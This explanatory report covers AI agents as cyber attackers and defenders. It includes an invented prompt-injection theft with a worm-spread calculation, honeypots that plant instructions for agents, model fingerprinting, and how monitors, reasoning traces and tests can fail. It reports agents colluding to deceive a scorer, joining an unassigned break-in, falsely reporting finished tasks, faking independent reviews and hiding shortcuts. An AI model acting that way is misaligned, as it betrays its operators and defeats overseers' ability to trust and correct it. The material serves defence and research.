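Luck also affects who wins a match. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a study that repeated the same attack 100 times with each agent and found success rates from 25 to 85 percent, depending on the model. An agent that succeeds half the time can easily lose a single match to a worse one. Balassone and colleagues used 20 different computers in their 23 matches, so they tried most computers only once.

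A 2026 test suggests that active defence still helps against AI attacks. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that the UK AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated break-in. But the model struggled to get into a well-protected network whose defenders were responding to it. Anthropic has since produced more capable models, so this result may not hold for long.

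### A defensive agent that nobody can reach

People could have interrupted any of these contests, but a NATO research group has designed defensive agents for situations in which nobody can. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) consider a military vehicle, ship or drone whose computers are infected with enemy malware. Normally, the computers would send data to specialists elsewhere, who would find and remove the malware. But in a battle the enemy may be jamming the radio, or the crew may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. The soldiers on board are unlikely to have the skills or time to remove the malware themselves.

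The group therefore places the agent on the vehicle. Commanders can observe, redirect and update the agent whenever they have a connection, but the group accepts that such remote control is "often impossible". Kott (2018), who chaired the group, gives another reason in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*. He expects future battlefields to hold perhaps a million connected devices per square kilometre, far more than people could supervise.

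Because people might be unable to stop the agent, its designers limit in advance what it is allowed to do. It may take destructive action, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it runs and only within rules its commanders have set. It may copy itself to another computer only in exceptional circumstances, and never outside its own side's network. The designers admit that it might still disable the computer it is defending, but argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the deaths an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

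In one of their examples, several agents work together. Infected maintenance equipment passes malware to a vehicle's main control computer. When the malware starts searching the vehicle's network for other systems, the agent on that computer notices and warns the other agents. The malware gets into the system that handles orders and changes a settings file, and the agent there detects the change. By the time the malware tries to take over the radio, the radio's agent is refusing all changes that lack special permission. The agents then disconnect their systems from one another, and the maintenance crew finds the malware.

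This example is easy because the vehicle is parked and can still contact its headquarters. Disconnecting every system is safe in a workshop but could be fatal in combat. The limits on where the agent may act protect outsiders, although the enemy's malware has no such limits. A fight between the agent and the malware can ruin one vehicle, but the agent can't carry the fight to a hospital's network.

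In 2018, Kott thought AI was not yet good enough for such an agent. Models have improved greatly since then, but the best ones run in data centres. A vehicle without a radio link would have to run its own model on a small, low-power computer.

### How researchers classify the failures

The hospital, the contests and the message board went wrong in different ways. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

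*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal get in each other's way. One experiment paired a model trained on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, with a model trained on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Two defensive agents from different suppliers could similarly undo each other's repairs.

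In *conflict*, agents with different goals end up with one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. The hospital loop is a conflict because the hospital loses its machines and the intruder loses its access. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as OpenAI's agents did when they worked on deceiving a scorer.

The report also describes seven conditions that make such failures more likely:

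- Agents have different information.
- Small errors spread through a network of agents.
- Training or competition rewards harmful traits.
- Agents' reactions to one another build up, as in the pricing loop.
- Agents can't make promises that others trust, or make threats that they can't take back.
- A group develops abilities or goals that no single member has.
- Attackers exploit the connections between agents.

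The February 2025 report described no known group of advanced AI agents that had developed its own goals or abilities and posed an obvious risk. OpenAI's agents came close to being such a group in July 2026, when they took part in a break-in that no operator had assigned to any of them.

Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, concentrates on security and lists eleven problems:

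| Problem | What happens |
|---|---|
| Privacy breaches and disinformation | Agents pass on secrets or false information |
| Secret collusion | Agents hide messages in ordinary-looking text |
| Adversarial stealth | An agent's harmful behaviour stays hidden, for instance until a trigger activates it |
| Exploitation | An agent uses others' computing power or data and gives nothing back |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents overwhelm a target or combine what each has found |
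| Heterogeneous attacks | Agents with different abilities and safeguards divide up a forbidden task |
| Oversight attacks | Agents evade or attack the systems that monitor them |
| Multi-agent emergence | Harmful behaviour develops among the agents without an outside attacker |
| Cascade attacks | One compromised agent or fault leads to many others |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents pursue their own operators' interests and ruin something they share |
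| Societal threats | Groups of agents manipulate people on a large scale |

The evidence for these problems varies widely. Jones and colleagues measured a heterogeneous attack, and the July 2026 incident involved several of the problems at once. For oversight attacks, Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a model wrote film reviews and tried to get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 percent of cases when told that the scorer was another AI model, and never when told that it was a person. But the researchers had first trained the model on 120 invented documents that mentioned this kind of manipulation, so the experiment shows that a model can use the technique unprompted but doesn't show that it would invent it.

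Both lists support the conclusion that testing each agent separately is not enough. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, each model would have passed a test of what it could do alone.

### A chain of three parties

An invented case shows how far attribution can get after a hijacking. In this case, A is a criminal, B is an accounting firm in Lyon, and C is a furniture maker that is one of the firm's clients.

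B's agent processes invoices and has a password for C's file server to collect them. A's agent emails B an invoice that contains an instruction in tiny white letters. B's agent reads the invoice and treats the hidden text as part of its task. It logs in to C's server, copies the customer list and sends it to an address that A controls.

C's logs show that a user logged in with B's correct password from B's usual network address, then copied a file that B had never opened. They contain no trace of A. If C investigates, it can establish that the attack came from B's machine and that B operates the agent. If B's provider cooperates, C can also learn which model the agent used. These findings are all correct, but they identify B, which did not intend the attack.

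| Party | What its records show | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| A | The making of the invoice and the arrival of the stolen list | Not sent the invoice |
| B | The invoice, the agent's reasoning trace and every command | Kept the agent from acting on text in documents, or required a person's approval before it sent data to a new address |
| C | A valid login and an unusual download | Given B's account access to the invoices only |

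Only B's records connect the theft to the invoice. If B has deleted them, or never kept any, investigators can trace the theft only as far as B, and the firm looks guilty. Even with the records, they can identify only the email account that sent the invoice, and A may have stolen that account from someone else.

A could have prevented the harm but didn't want to. Of the others, B was in the best position to prevent it, because B chose what its agent could read and what the agent could do without asking. C could have limited the damage without knowing anything about AI, because an account that can open only the invoices can't leak the customer list. Who has to pay for the damage is a separate legal question.

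A may also never have intended the theft. A might have told its agent to find out who buys a certain brand of furniture, and the agent might have planted the instruction on its own initiative. B's and C's logs would look the same as if A had intended the theft. Only A's harness, or the provider of A's model, would have a record of what A had asked for.

Hijacked agents can also hijack others. Suppose the hidden text includes an instruction to copy it into outgoing messages. If 30 other agents read each hijacked agent's messages and 5 percent of them obey, each hijacked agent hijacks 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 more on average. The spread grows when this number is above 1, and at 1.5 the tenth generation would contain about 58 agents. If better safeguards reduced the share that obey to 2 percent, the number would fall to 0.6 and the spread would soon die out. Operators therefore don't need perfect safeguards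 to stop such an outbreak, but one careful operator can't stop it if most of the others do nothing.

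## What can monitoring reveal about agents' behaviour?

The furniture maker could see that someone had copied its customer list, but only the accounting firm's records contained the hidden instruction that caused the theft. Observers can learn different things about any agent depending on where they watch it from. They may want to know whether an agent is present, which model and operator are behind it, how it works, or what it is trying to achieve.

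| Where to watch | What it shows best | What it usually misses | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs | Method: commands, logins, copied files | The operator and the agent's instructions | The victim and its investigators |
| Network traffic | Presence, sometimes the product | The content of encrypted messages | Network owners, internet providers, eavesdroppers |
| Honeypots | Presence and method, sometimes the model | Attackers who never visit or who recognise the decoy | Whoever runs the honeypot |
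| Provider's usage records | Identity of the account, prompts and outputs | Work done on other companies' models | The provider and anyone it informs |
| Messages between agents | Shared plans and division of labour | Whatever the agents don't tell one another | The operators and the channel's host |
| Reasoning traces | The goals an agent writes down | Influences that the agent doesn't write down | The operator or provider |

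### Traces in a victim's logs

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), published in November 2026, describes a series of campaigns in which attackers handed their break-ins over to agents. Dekel and Fakterman work for Unit 42, which tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, against targets in government, logistics, education and other fields. Each began when the attacker broke into a web application and installed a web shell, a small program that runs commands sent to it through a web page. A person chose the objective, and the agent then explored the network, collected credentials and moved to other machines. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports Unit 42's main figures.

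The change of operator was visible in the timing of the commands. The median gap between them was 23.9 seconds while a person was typing and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or one every 10.5 seconds on average, which suggests that agents alternate between rapid bursts and pauses.

Ordinary scripts are just as fast, so what the agents wrote was better evidence of a model than their speed. In every campaign, they divided their commands into sections with decorated headings and added comments that explained far more than a programmer would. In more than half, their scripts also contained step-by-step notes on what the agent was doing and why. The agents also adapted. When one failed to gain greater privileges on a machine, it tried five techniques in turn. A script could do this only if its author had foreseen each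 failure.

Unit 42 probably recognised some of these campaigns as the work of agents because of traces such as headings and comments. If so, other agents may leave no headings, even though every campaign here contained them, and we can't tell how many such agents there are. Current models also tend to write these headings and comments, but newer models may not.

Elastic, a company that sells security-monitoring software, lists further signs from the Hugging Face break-in. Agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, and followed technically strong moves with malformed commands. Their searches contained the names of benchmark tasks, which revealed part of their objective. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alerts and not as grounds for blocking anyone, since people also mistype commands and repeat themselves.

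Elastic recommends basing alerts on outcomes, such as a program that normally processes datasets opening a command line or collecting passwords. These alerts work against any intruder, so they are better at detecting a break-in than at showing that an agent carried it out.

Logs are least reliable for showing who was behind an action. When an intruder takes over a program, the logs can record the intruder's commands under that program's legitimate account. Faisal adds that agents write new code for each attack, so investigators have no stable fingerprint to connect the attack with a particular group.

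Even an attacker's own records may not show which attacks worked. Unit 42 had the files that knaithe's agent exposed, but could confirm only three successful break-ins among more than 460 targets, according to IT Brew. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) describes another Unit 42 investigation, which covered 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at ten of the organisations, but could not link every operation to a target.

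### What network traffic gives away

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size, timing or the addresses it travels between. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that these patterns can be enough to recognise an agent. The researchers gave agents prompts designed to exercise their different functions, recorded the resulting traffic and trained a neural network to tell the agents apart. An eavesdropper could then track which agents a person uses over time and infer private facts about the person, such as that someone who consults a medical agent every day is probably ill or caring for someone who is.

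This method recognises agents that ordinary people use, and it requires monitoring the traffic between the user, the agent and its tools. The victim of an attack can rarely do this, because the agent calls its model from the machine where the harness runs, which usually belongs to the attacker or another victim. The victim's own network carries only the agent's commands and their results.

The ransomware case, in which the attacker used the victim's own AI service, was an exception. Even then, calls to a model are weak evidence of an attack, because developers routinely make them. Elastic advises companies to record such connections to learn what is normal, but not to treat them as malicious by themselves.

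### What honeypots have caught

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so any attempt to break into it deserves attention. But nearly all of these attempts come from simple scripts, and it is hard to pick out the ones that come from AI agents.

Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to identify AI agents among attackers in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a paper for Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI. They set up a server that looked vulnerable and planted instructions in its replies. Any visitor that followed the instructions counted as a potential agent, because a language model can understand and follow them while a script ignores them. To exclude people, the researchers also measured how fast visitors responded. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, and a person needs several seconds to read and type. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attacks and eight potential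 agents.

The timing test can rule out a person, but it can't distinguish an agent from a script, because most of the scripts that attacked the honeypot also responded within 1.7 seconds. Only the planted instructions can be used to tell agents and scripts apart.

Palisade Research's running count, named *LLM Agent Honeypot* like its paper, had reached 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025. Palisade classed fourteen as potential agents because they followed the planted instructions, and three of those as confirmed agents because they also passed the timing test. The fourteen came from only seven internet addresses, and there may have been even fewer operators.

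Fourteen in 16.6 million is less than one in a million, but this rate is a poor estimate of how many attacks agents carry out now, because the count ended before most of the campaigns in this report. The count also covers only one kind of decoy, whereas the attackers Unit 42 tracked broke in through companies' web applications. It also leaves out every agent that saw the planted instructions and ignored them.

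Newer models tend to recognise this trick. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, planted an instruction that asked attacking agents to report which model they ran on. Agents running on five models carried out 30 attacks, and none gave its own model's name. They sent something to the requested address 27 times, so the instruction still revealed that an agent was there. The researchers could analyse the agents' reactions in 21 of these attacks. In all 21 the agent recognised the instruction as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 it concluded that the whole machine was a trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operators.

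The longer a honeypot keeps an agent engaged, the more chances the defender has to observe the agent's tactics and goals. *Honeyval* (2026) compared honeypots that follow fixed rules with ones in which an AI model writes the server's replies. Test agents interacted with the AI-powered honeypots about 2.6 times as long on average. Running these honeypots also cost less than running the agents that attacked them. The agents found the AI-powered honeypots harder to recognise than the rule-based ones, but still identified them better than chance.

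Whether an agent recognises a honeypot also depends on what its operator has told it. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent called Rouxii identified 97 percent of open-source honeypots when its instructions included clues to look for, but only 19 percent without them. Honeypot data therefore probably over-represent careless operators, much like data from the exposed servers that researchers have studied.

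### Identifying the model from its behaviour

Pasquini and colleagues also found a better way to identify the model an attacker uses. They built decoy services that appear to hold valuable credentials, and made the agent complete ordinary-looking paperwork before it could get them. One service prompts the agent to state which model it runs on during connection setup, then to write a few short texts, such as a maintenance log entry.

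Most of the accuracy in identifying an agent's model comes from asking the agent what it is. Agents often gave several names, and in 32 percent of the attacks at least one was false. Many of the false names belonged to retired models, and agents running on 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be the same old version of Claude. The researchers therefore made a list of common false names and accepted the first plausible name that wasn't on it. This rule identified the right model in 89 percent of attacks, compared with 76 percent for taking the first name the agent gave.

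When an agent gives no usable name, the researchers identify its model by its writing style, which they call its accent. A program counts how often sequences of two to five characters occur in the agent's texts and picks the model whose stored average is closest. This method alone was right in 45 percent of attacks on one service and 54 percent on another, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing among 15 models. Combining names and writing style gave an accuracy of 90 to 92 percent.

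When an operator wants to hide which model an agent uses, the agent's writing style is a more useful clue than the name it gives. In a test with six models, agents instructed to give a false name did so in 92 percent of attacks. The accuracy of the stated names fell from 95 to 8 percent, while the accuracy of identifying models by writing style fell only from 81 to 77 percent. Identifying a model in a real attack would be harder, because the program that analysed writing style in the test already had examples of every model doing the same task.

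The harness also leaves traces, because harnesses differ in how long they let a command run, whether they hide passwords before the model can read them, and whether they run several commands at once. The researchers used these differences to correctly identify which of four harnesses an attack used 92 percent of the time. About half of these identifications relied on weaker hints that the model could also have produced.

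Other researchers have worked with different evidence:

| Study | Evidence | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Stated names and writing in decoy services | 15 models | 90–92% correct |
| Pasquini and colleagues | How the harness handles commands | 4 harnesses | 92% correct |
| Trace, as Pasquini and colleagues describe it | Commands typed in a honeypot | 7 models, one per family | 98% correct |
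| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Clicks, scrolling and timing on websites | 14 models | F1 of 45–96%, depending on model and task |

Trace has the highest figure, but it was tested in a single scenario, on the same kind of sessions it was trained on. It also had to distinguish only between model families, which is easier than telling two versions of the same model apart.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing harmless tasks. Each of 14 models attempted 1,050 searches and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script in the web page recorded its actions. A program then tried to identify the model from those actions, and timing was the most informative clue. The F1 score in the table combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of a model's visits that the program recognises.

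The results depended heavily on the harness. A program trained on one harness did little better than guessing when the same models ran in another, though training on both brought the average score back to between 74 and 81 percent. The program also had trouble with models it had not been trained on. The researchers measured how well it ranked visits by these unknown models above visits by known ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks, but only 0.38 on another for Seed-2.0-Lite, which was the easiest model to recognise when the program had been trained on it.

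These studies provide good evidence that models have recognisable habits, but weaker evidence that investigators can identify models in real attacks. Pasquini and colleagues could not include many of the most capable commercial models in their tests, because those models refused the attack tasks. The researchers have begun to put their decoys on the internet and have recorded a few real attempts. The decoy identified one attacking agent as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although the laboratory tests had included neither that model nor that harness. In a real attack, the researchers have no known answer against which to check such a result.

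Even a correct identification of the model may be weak evidence of who the operator is. Suppose the test identifies the right model 90 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 14. If it identifies a certain DeepSeek model, the likelihood ratio in favour of that model over any other candidate is 0.9 ÷ (0.1 ÷ 14), or about 126. Now suppose a suspected group always uses this model, but so do 40 percent of other attackers. The test would identify it in 90 percent of the group's attacks and about 36 percent of everyone else's, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the group is only about 2.5. The model's name is more useful for finding the provider, which may have a record of the account.

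Attackers can use the same methods. Lugoloobi and colleagues present their result mainly as a danger to people who send agents to browse for them, because the operator of a malicious website who identifies the model can choose the manipulation most likely to work on it.

### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

Lugoloobi and colleagues assume the visitor is already known to be an agent. Finding the few malicious sessions among many harmless ones is often harder than identifying the model afterwards.

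Suppose that a company sees a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

Although the detector classifies 99 percent of sessions correctly, only about 1 percent of its alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 840 hours to check them all.

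Catching every attack would add one true alarm and leave all the false ones. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would cut the false alarms to about 100, so roughly half of the alarms would be real. A second detector could achieve much the same result by checking only the sessions that the first had flagged. If it had the first detector's original error rates, 98 true and 100 false alarms would remain. But this works only if the two make different mistakes, since two detectors that both react to fast commands will flag the same harmless scripts.

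When agents are very rare, a rule for detecting them must produce very few false alarms. Palisade found 14 potential agents in 16.6 million interactions. If just one ordinary visit in a million had matched its rule by accident, there would have been about 17 false alarms, more than the number of potential agents it found. The result is informative only because a script is extremely unlikely to follow a written instruction. A rule based on speed would have flagged most of the scripts as well.

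These figures also explain why Elastic uses its signs of an agent only as context. A repeated command may be typical of agents, but harmless repeated commands vastly outnumber attacks.

### What providers can read, and what they can't

A provider can often see what an operator asked for, but it also gets false alarms, because security testers legitimately ask agents to look for the same flaws as criminals do.

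Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* notes that the espionage campaign of September 2025 first showed up in Claude Code's inputs and outputs, but only when viewed in aggregate. A provider that checks each request separately could miss such a campaign.

An operator who uses several models also splits the evidence among the models' providers. IT Brew reports that in knaithe's campaign, a DeepSeek model drove the attacking agent, while the operator used Claude Code to test connections and check proxies. Anthropic's records of that work would show routine network tasks.

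If the operator runs an open-weight model, there are no provider records. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of running such a model in cloud systems it had broken into. The owner of those systems might notice the extra computing load.

### Messages between agents

An investigator who sees only one agent's commands may not realise that the agent is part of a group. Messages between agents can reveal this, as they did with OpenAI's agents, whose message board recorded which agent had proposed a plan and which had taken on each task. Normally only the operators and the company that hosts the channel can read such messages, but on Moltbook, the leak that exposed agents' login tokens also exposed their private conversations.

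Agents may give one another or their operators wrong information. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of AI agents in realistic conditions, found several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer system showed they had not. An investigator relying on such a report might conclude that an agent had deleted stolen data that was still there. Messages are better evidence of what agents planned than of what they did, so investigators need to compare them with logs.

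Agents can also write messages to mislead whoever reads them. Willison (2026) quotes a case from a research paper in which two agent accounts on GitHub discussed a malicious change to a program. The second account wrote that it had reviewed the code itself and found no malware, and the first thanked it for the independent check. A summary of the reasoning behind these posts shows that the model planned to delay a post "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". A reader who saw only the posts would think that two strangers agreed.

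### Why actions don't settle the goal

Suppose an agent on a company's network opens a file of passwords. It may be working for a thief or for a security tester the company hired. It may also be an office agent that needs a password for its task and has gone further than its operator wanted, or one that an outsider has hijacked. If all four agents would be equally likely to open the file, the likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is 1, so seeing the file opened doesn't change their relative odds.

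Watching an agent for longer doesn't change the odds between two explanations of its behaviour if each further action is equally likely under both. The observer needs to see an action that is more likely under one explanation than the other. For example, the tester's agent might report the passwords and stop, while the thief's agent uses them to copy the customer records. But an observer who waits to see the records copied is too late to prevent the theft.

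Hugging Face misjudged the agents' main motive despite having thousands of their commands, because agents looking for answers searched the same systems as those looking for the scorer.

Reasoning traces can show an agent's stated purpose, the alternatives it considered, and whether it knew it was exceeding its task, even before it acts. Its actions alone don't provide this information. But a trace may not mention everything that influenced the agent's choice, and sometimes the reader sees only a summary, as in Willison's example. Other parts of an agent's record can also be false, as the faked results in OpenAI's transcripts show.

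Training can make reasoning traces less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that after a training run accidentally penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts less often but took more shortcuts without mentioning them. Developers who penalise bad intentions in a trace may therefore remove the warning without stopping the behaviour.

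Tests have a related weakness, because an agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test. That suspicion makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model would behave worse elsewhere.

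An agent's reasoning traces are still the best evidence of its goals, especially when they match its actions. If an agent writes about stealing a file and then steals it, there is little doubt that it meant to. A trace that mentions nothing harmful is much weaker evidence that the agent's goal was harmless. Victims seldom have the traces, and the notes that Unit 42 found in agents' scripts are only fragments of such reasoning.

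### Monitoring agents across Europe

Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the think tank Carnegie Europe in July 2026, argue that the EU needs a strategy for monitoring autonomous agents in real time, and that it should invest in AI defences and depend less on the most advanced American models. In their view, existing cybersecurity frameworks are based on the assumption that attackers are human, operators are identifiable and attacks proceed one step at a time, and will work poorly against agents that operate continuously and in large numbers. They think European policymakers have years, not decades, to adapt.

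The Hugging Face case supports sharing evidence quickly, since Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence only a week after the attack had ended. A shared system that compared stolen credentials and server names as companies reported them might have found the match sooner, but only if OpenAI had recognised that it had something to report.

Monitoring raises a serious privacy objection, which grows stronger as authorities seek to learn more. Network traffic may be enough to detect agents, but the study of traffic patterns shows that it can also reveal facts about their users. To judge an agent's goal, authorities would want prompts and reasoning traces, which contain business secrets and personal requests. With the detector in the example above, they would examine about 100 innocent sessions for every real attack.

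Checking the alarms could also require a huge workforce. If the same detector monitored a billion sessions a day, with the same share of attacks, it would raise about 10 million alarms. At five minutes each, checking them would occupy more than 100,000 people working eight hours a day. AI models would have to do most of the sorting, as they do in Elastic's software, which groups thousands of alerts into a few probable attacks. This saves labour but requires computing power, and a sorting mistake could hide a real attack.

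Dependence on providers would be harder to overcome with money alone. American companies hold many of the most useful records, and their models are among the best tools for analysing attacks. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. A European monitoring system built on such models could lose access to them if another government ordered it. Commercial models could also refuse to examine attack data, as Hugging Face found.

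Europe could avoid some of these problems by starting with honeypots and with logs that victims agree to share. Neither requires access to innocent people's prompts, and an open-weight model on European computers could analyse the data from both. Such a system would detect attacks and identify some of the models behind them, but it would seldom reveal who sent the agents or what they were trying to achieve.

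## Could agents be made traceable by design?

With honeypots and shared logs, investigators have to work out who sent an agent from the traces it leaves. Agents could instead carry an identifier, a verifiable credential that links an agent to its operator or provider. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such links to number plates, which connect a car to a person through a registry.

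### How a signed request works

The accounting firm in Lyon, whose agent collects invoices from a furniture maker's server, could use an identifier as follows:

1. The firm registers its agent with a provider or another registrar, which checks who the firm is.
2. The firm receives a private key for signing requests and publishes a matching public key at a web address it controls.
3. Whenever the agent contacts the furniture maker, its harness signs the request with the private key and adds the web address.
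4. The furniture maker's server fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
5. If the agent misbehaves, the furniture maker reports it to the registrar, which can contact the firm or suspend the identifier.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on how agents sign their requests and how sites check the signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose identifying each agent by a web address. A site can then check an agent it has never dealt with, and can limit or block the address as it would an IP address. The operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the address stays the same.

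A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission for what it is asking. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an agent's identity, so a signature doesn't show that an AI model is involved either.

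The signature also can't show whether the rightful owner still holds the key. If a thief copies the firm's private key, the firm can only remove the matching public key from its web address. Sites store public keys to save time, so the thief's signatures stay valid at each site until the stored copy expires. In Meunier and Major's example, that takes up to a day, long enough for an agent to perform thousands of actions. A thief who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse it without the key, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

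Meunier and Major's scheme gives sites no way to report abuse or warn one another. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up a new one. They do not try to prevent this, because they designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

### Which agent, and what it may do

Thousands of agents can share one web address. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate identifier for each instance of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The identifier would link to information such as past incidents and any other agents the instance created. If a forum, a search engine and a shop complained about the same identifier, the provider could see that one agent was causing the trouble and shut it down.

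In one example from Chan and colleagues, a criminal's agent creates sub-agents through several providers to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might also trace them through IP addresses, but more slowly. Users could also break the links by manually copying the text of one session into a new one.

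A site can identify an agent without knowing what the agent's user has allowed it to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding that information by extending OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there, and then signs a delegation token. This digital document refers to both the user's identity and the agent's, and sets out what the agent may do and when that permission ends.

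*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) gives an example of a similar token for an email assistant. The token names the model, the provider, the particular agent and the user, and is valid for 24 hours. Its listed permissions cover reading and drafting emails and viewing a calendar, but not sending emails.

A signature alone would not have prevented the theft of the furniture maker's customer list, because the hijacked agent would have signed its requests correctly. The signature would have identified the accounting firm, which the password already did. A delegation token limited to invoices would have prevented the theft if the furniture maker's server had enforced the limit. South and colleagues recommend strict limits on which files and services an agent can use, because these limits still apply when someone tricks the model. They work best for hijacked agents and agents that exceed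 their task, since the operators of those agents have no reason to evade the limits.

### Where the standards stand

The IETF's working group on authenticating bots began in October 2025 and was due to submit its specifications by the end of April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, an online guide. Meunier and Major's draft is not yet a standard. The group adopted it as a working document only on 1 September, according to the history of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

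Some companies already use the scheme. According to the guide, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator browsing agent, Google is experimenting with signatures, and services run by Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel check them. Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies, also checks signatures and lets its customers allow, delay or block signed traffic. But most web requests still carry no signature, according to Meunier and Major.

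NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project. It would adapt existing standards so that organisations could trace an action to an agent and then to the person who gave it permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST was still presenting its next steps in November.

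Companies that sell agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes. An investigator who finds an identifier must first work out which company issued it.

### Checking who the customer is

An identifier leads to an operator only if someone has checked who the operator is. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and researchers have proposed that companies renting out computing power do the same. AI providers could also check customers before giving them access to powerful models. Cloud companies could then connect a verified name to their records of which machines a customer rented, when, and who paid, and model providers could connect one to a customer's prompts.

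In the Antwerp case, a passport check on whoever rented the Finnish server would have given the investigator a name, but possibly the wrong one. Criminals can use stolen documents or pay someone else to open the account. They can also buy chips in shops, rent from small companies that check less carefully, or break into someone else's cloud account. AI may make the checks easier to pass, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested models for this skill.

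Checks by cloud companies and model providers would catch different attackers. An operator who uses a commercial model needs only a small server for the harness, so a rule that covers only large purchases of computing power would miss them, but the model provider's check would still apply. An operator who runs a large open-weight model avoids the model provider's check but needs powerful chips, and might have to pass the cloud company's check to rent them.

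*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find the account behind an agent without registering agents in advance. An authority, such as the police, places a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference code in a support message. It then asks model providers to search their logs for the signal within a short period. The provider that finds it can identify the account. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator did not try to evade it.

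An attacker could filter out strange codes before the model reads them. The researchers therefore also tested signals that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of subject, layout and style on a web page. Removing these would make the task harder for the agent.

Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI's agents sooner with this method if OpenAI's searchable logs had included its internal evaluations. But like any search of provider records, the method fails against models that operators run themselves, and it leads to the wrong person if the account is stolen.

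### Attackers without identifiers

One objection is that attackers will not put identifiers on their agents. Chan and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that sites could restrict agents without them, for instance by limiting how many requests they can make. They compare this to HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, which became normal without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. But site owners had a reason to adopt HTTPS because they wanted visitors, while an intruder would rather have its agent pass for a person.

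To restrict unidentified agents, a site must therefore recognise them. Automated systems made 57.4 percent of requests for web content in June 2026, according to Cloudflare figures reported by PPC Land. Suppose that a site receives a million requests in these proportions and that a tenth of the automated ones are signed. Suppose also that its detector recognises 95 percent of the unsigned automated requests and mistakes 1 percent of people's requests for automated ones:

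574,000 × 0.9 = 516,600 unsigned automated requests

516,600 × 0.05 = 25,830 that get through

426,000 × 0.01 = 4,260 requests from people that the site blocks

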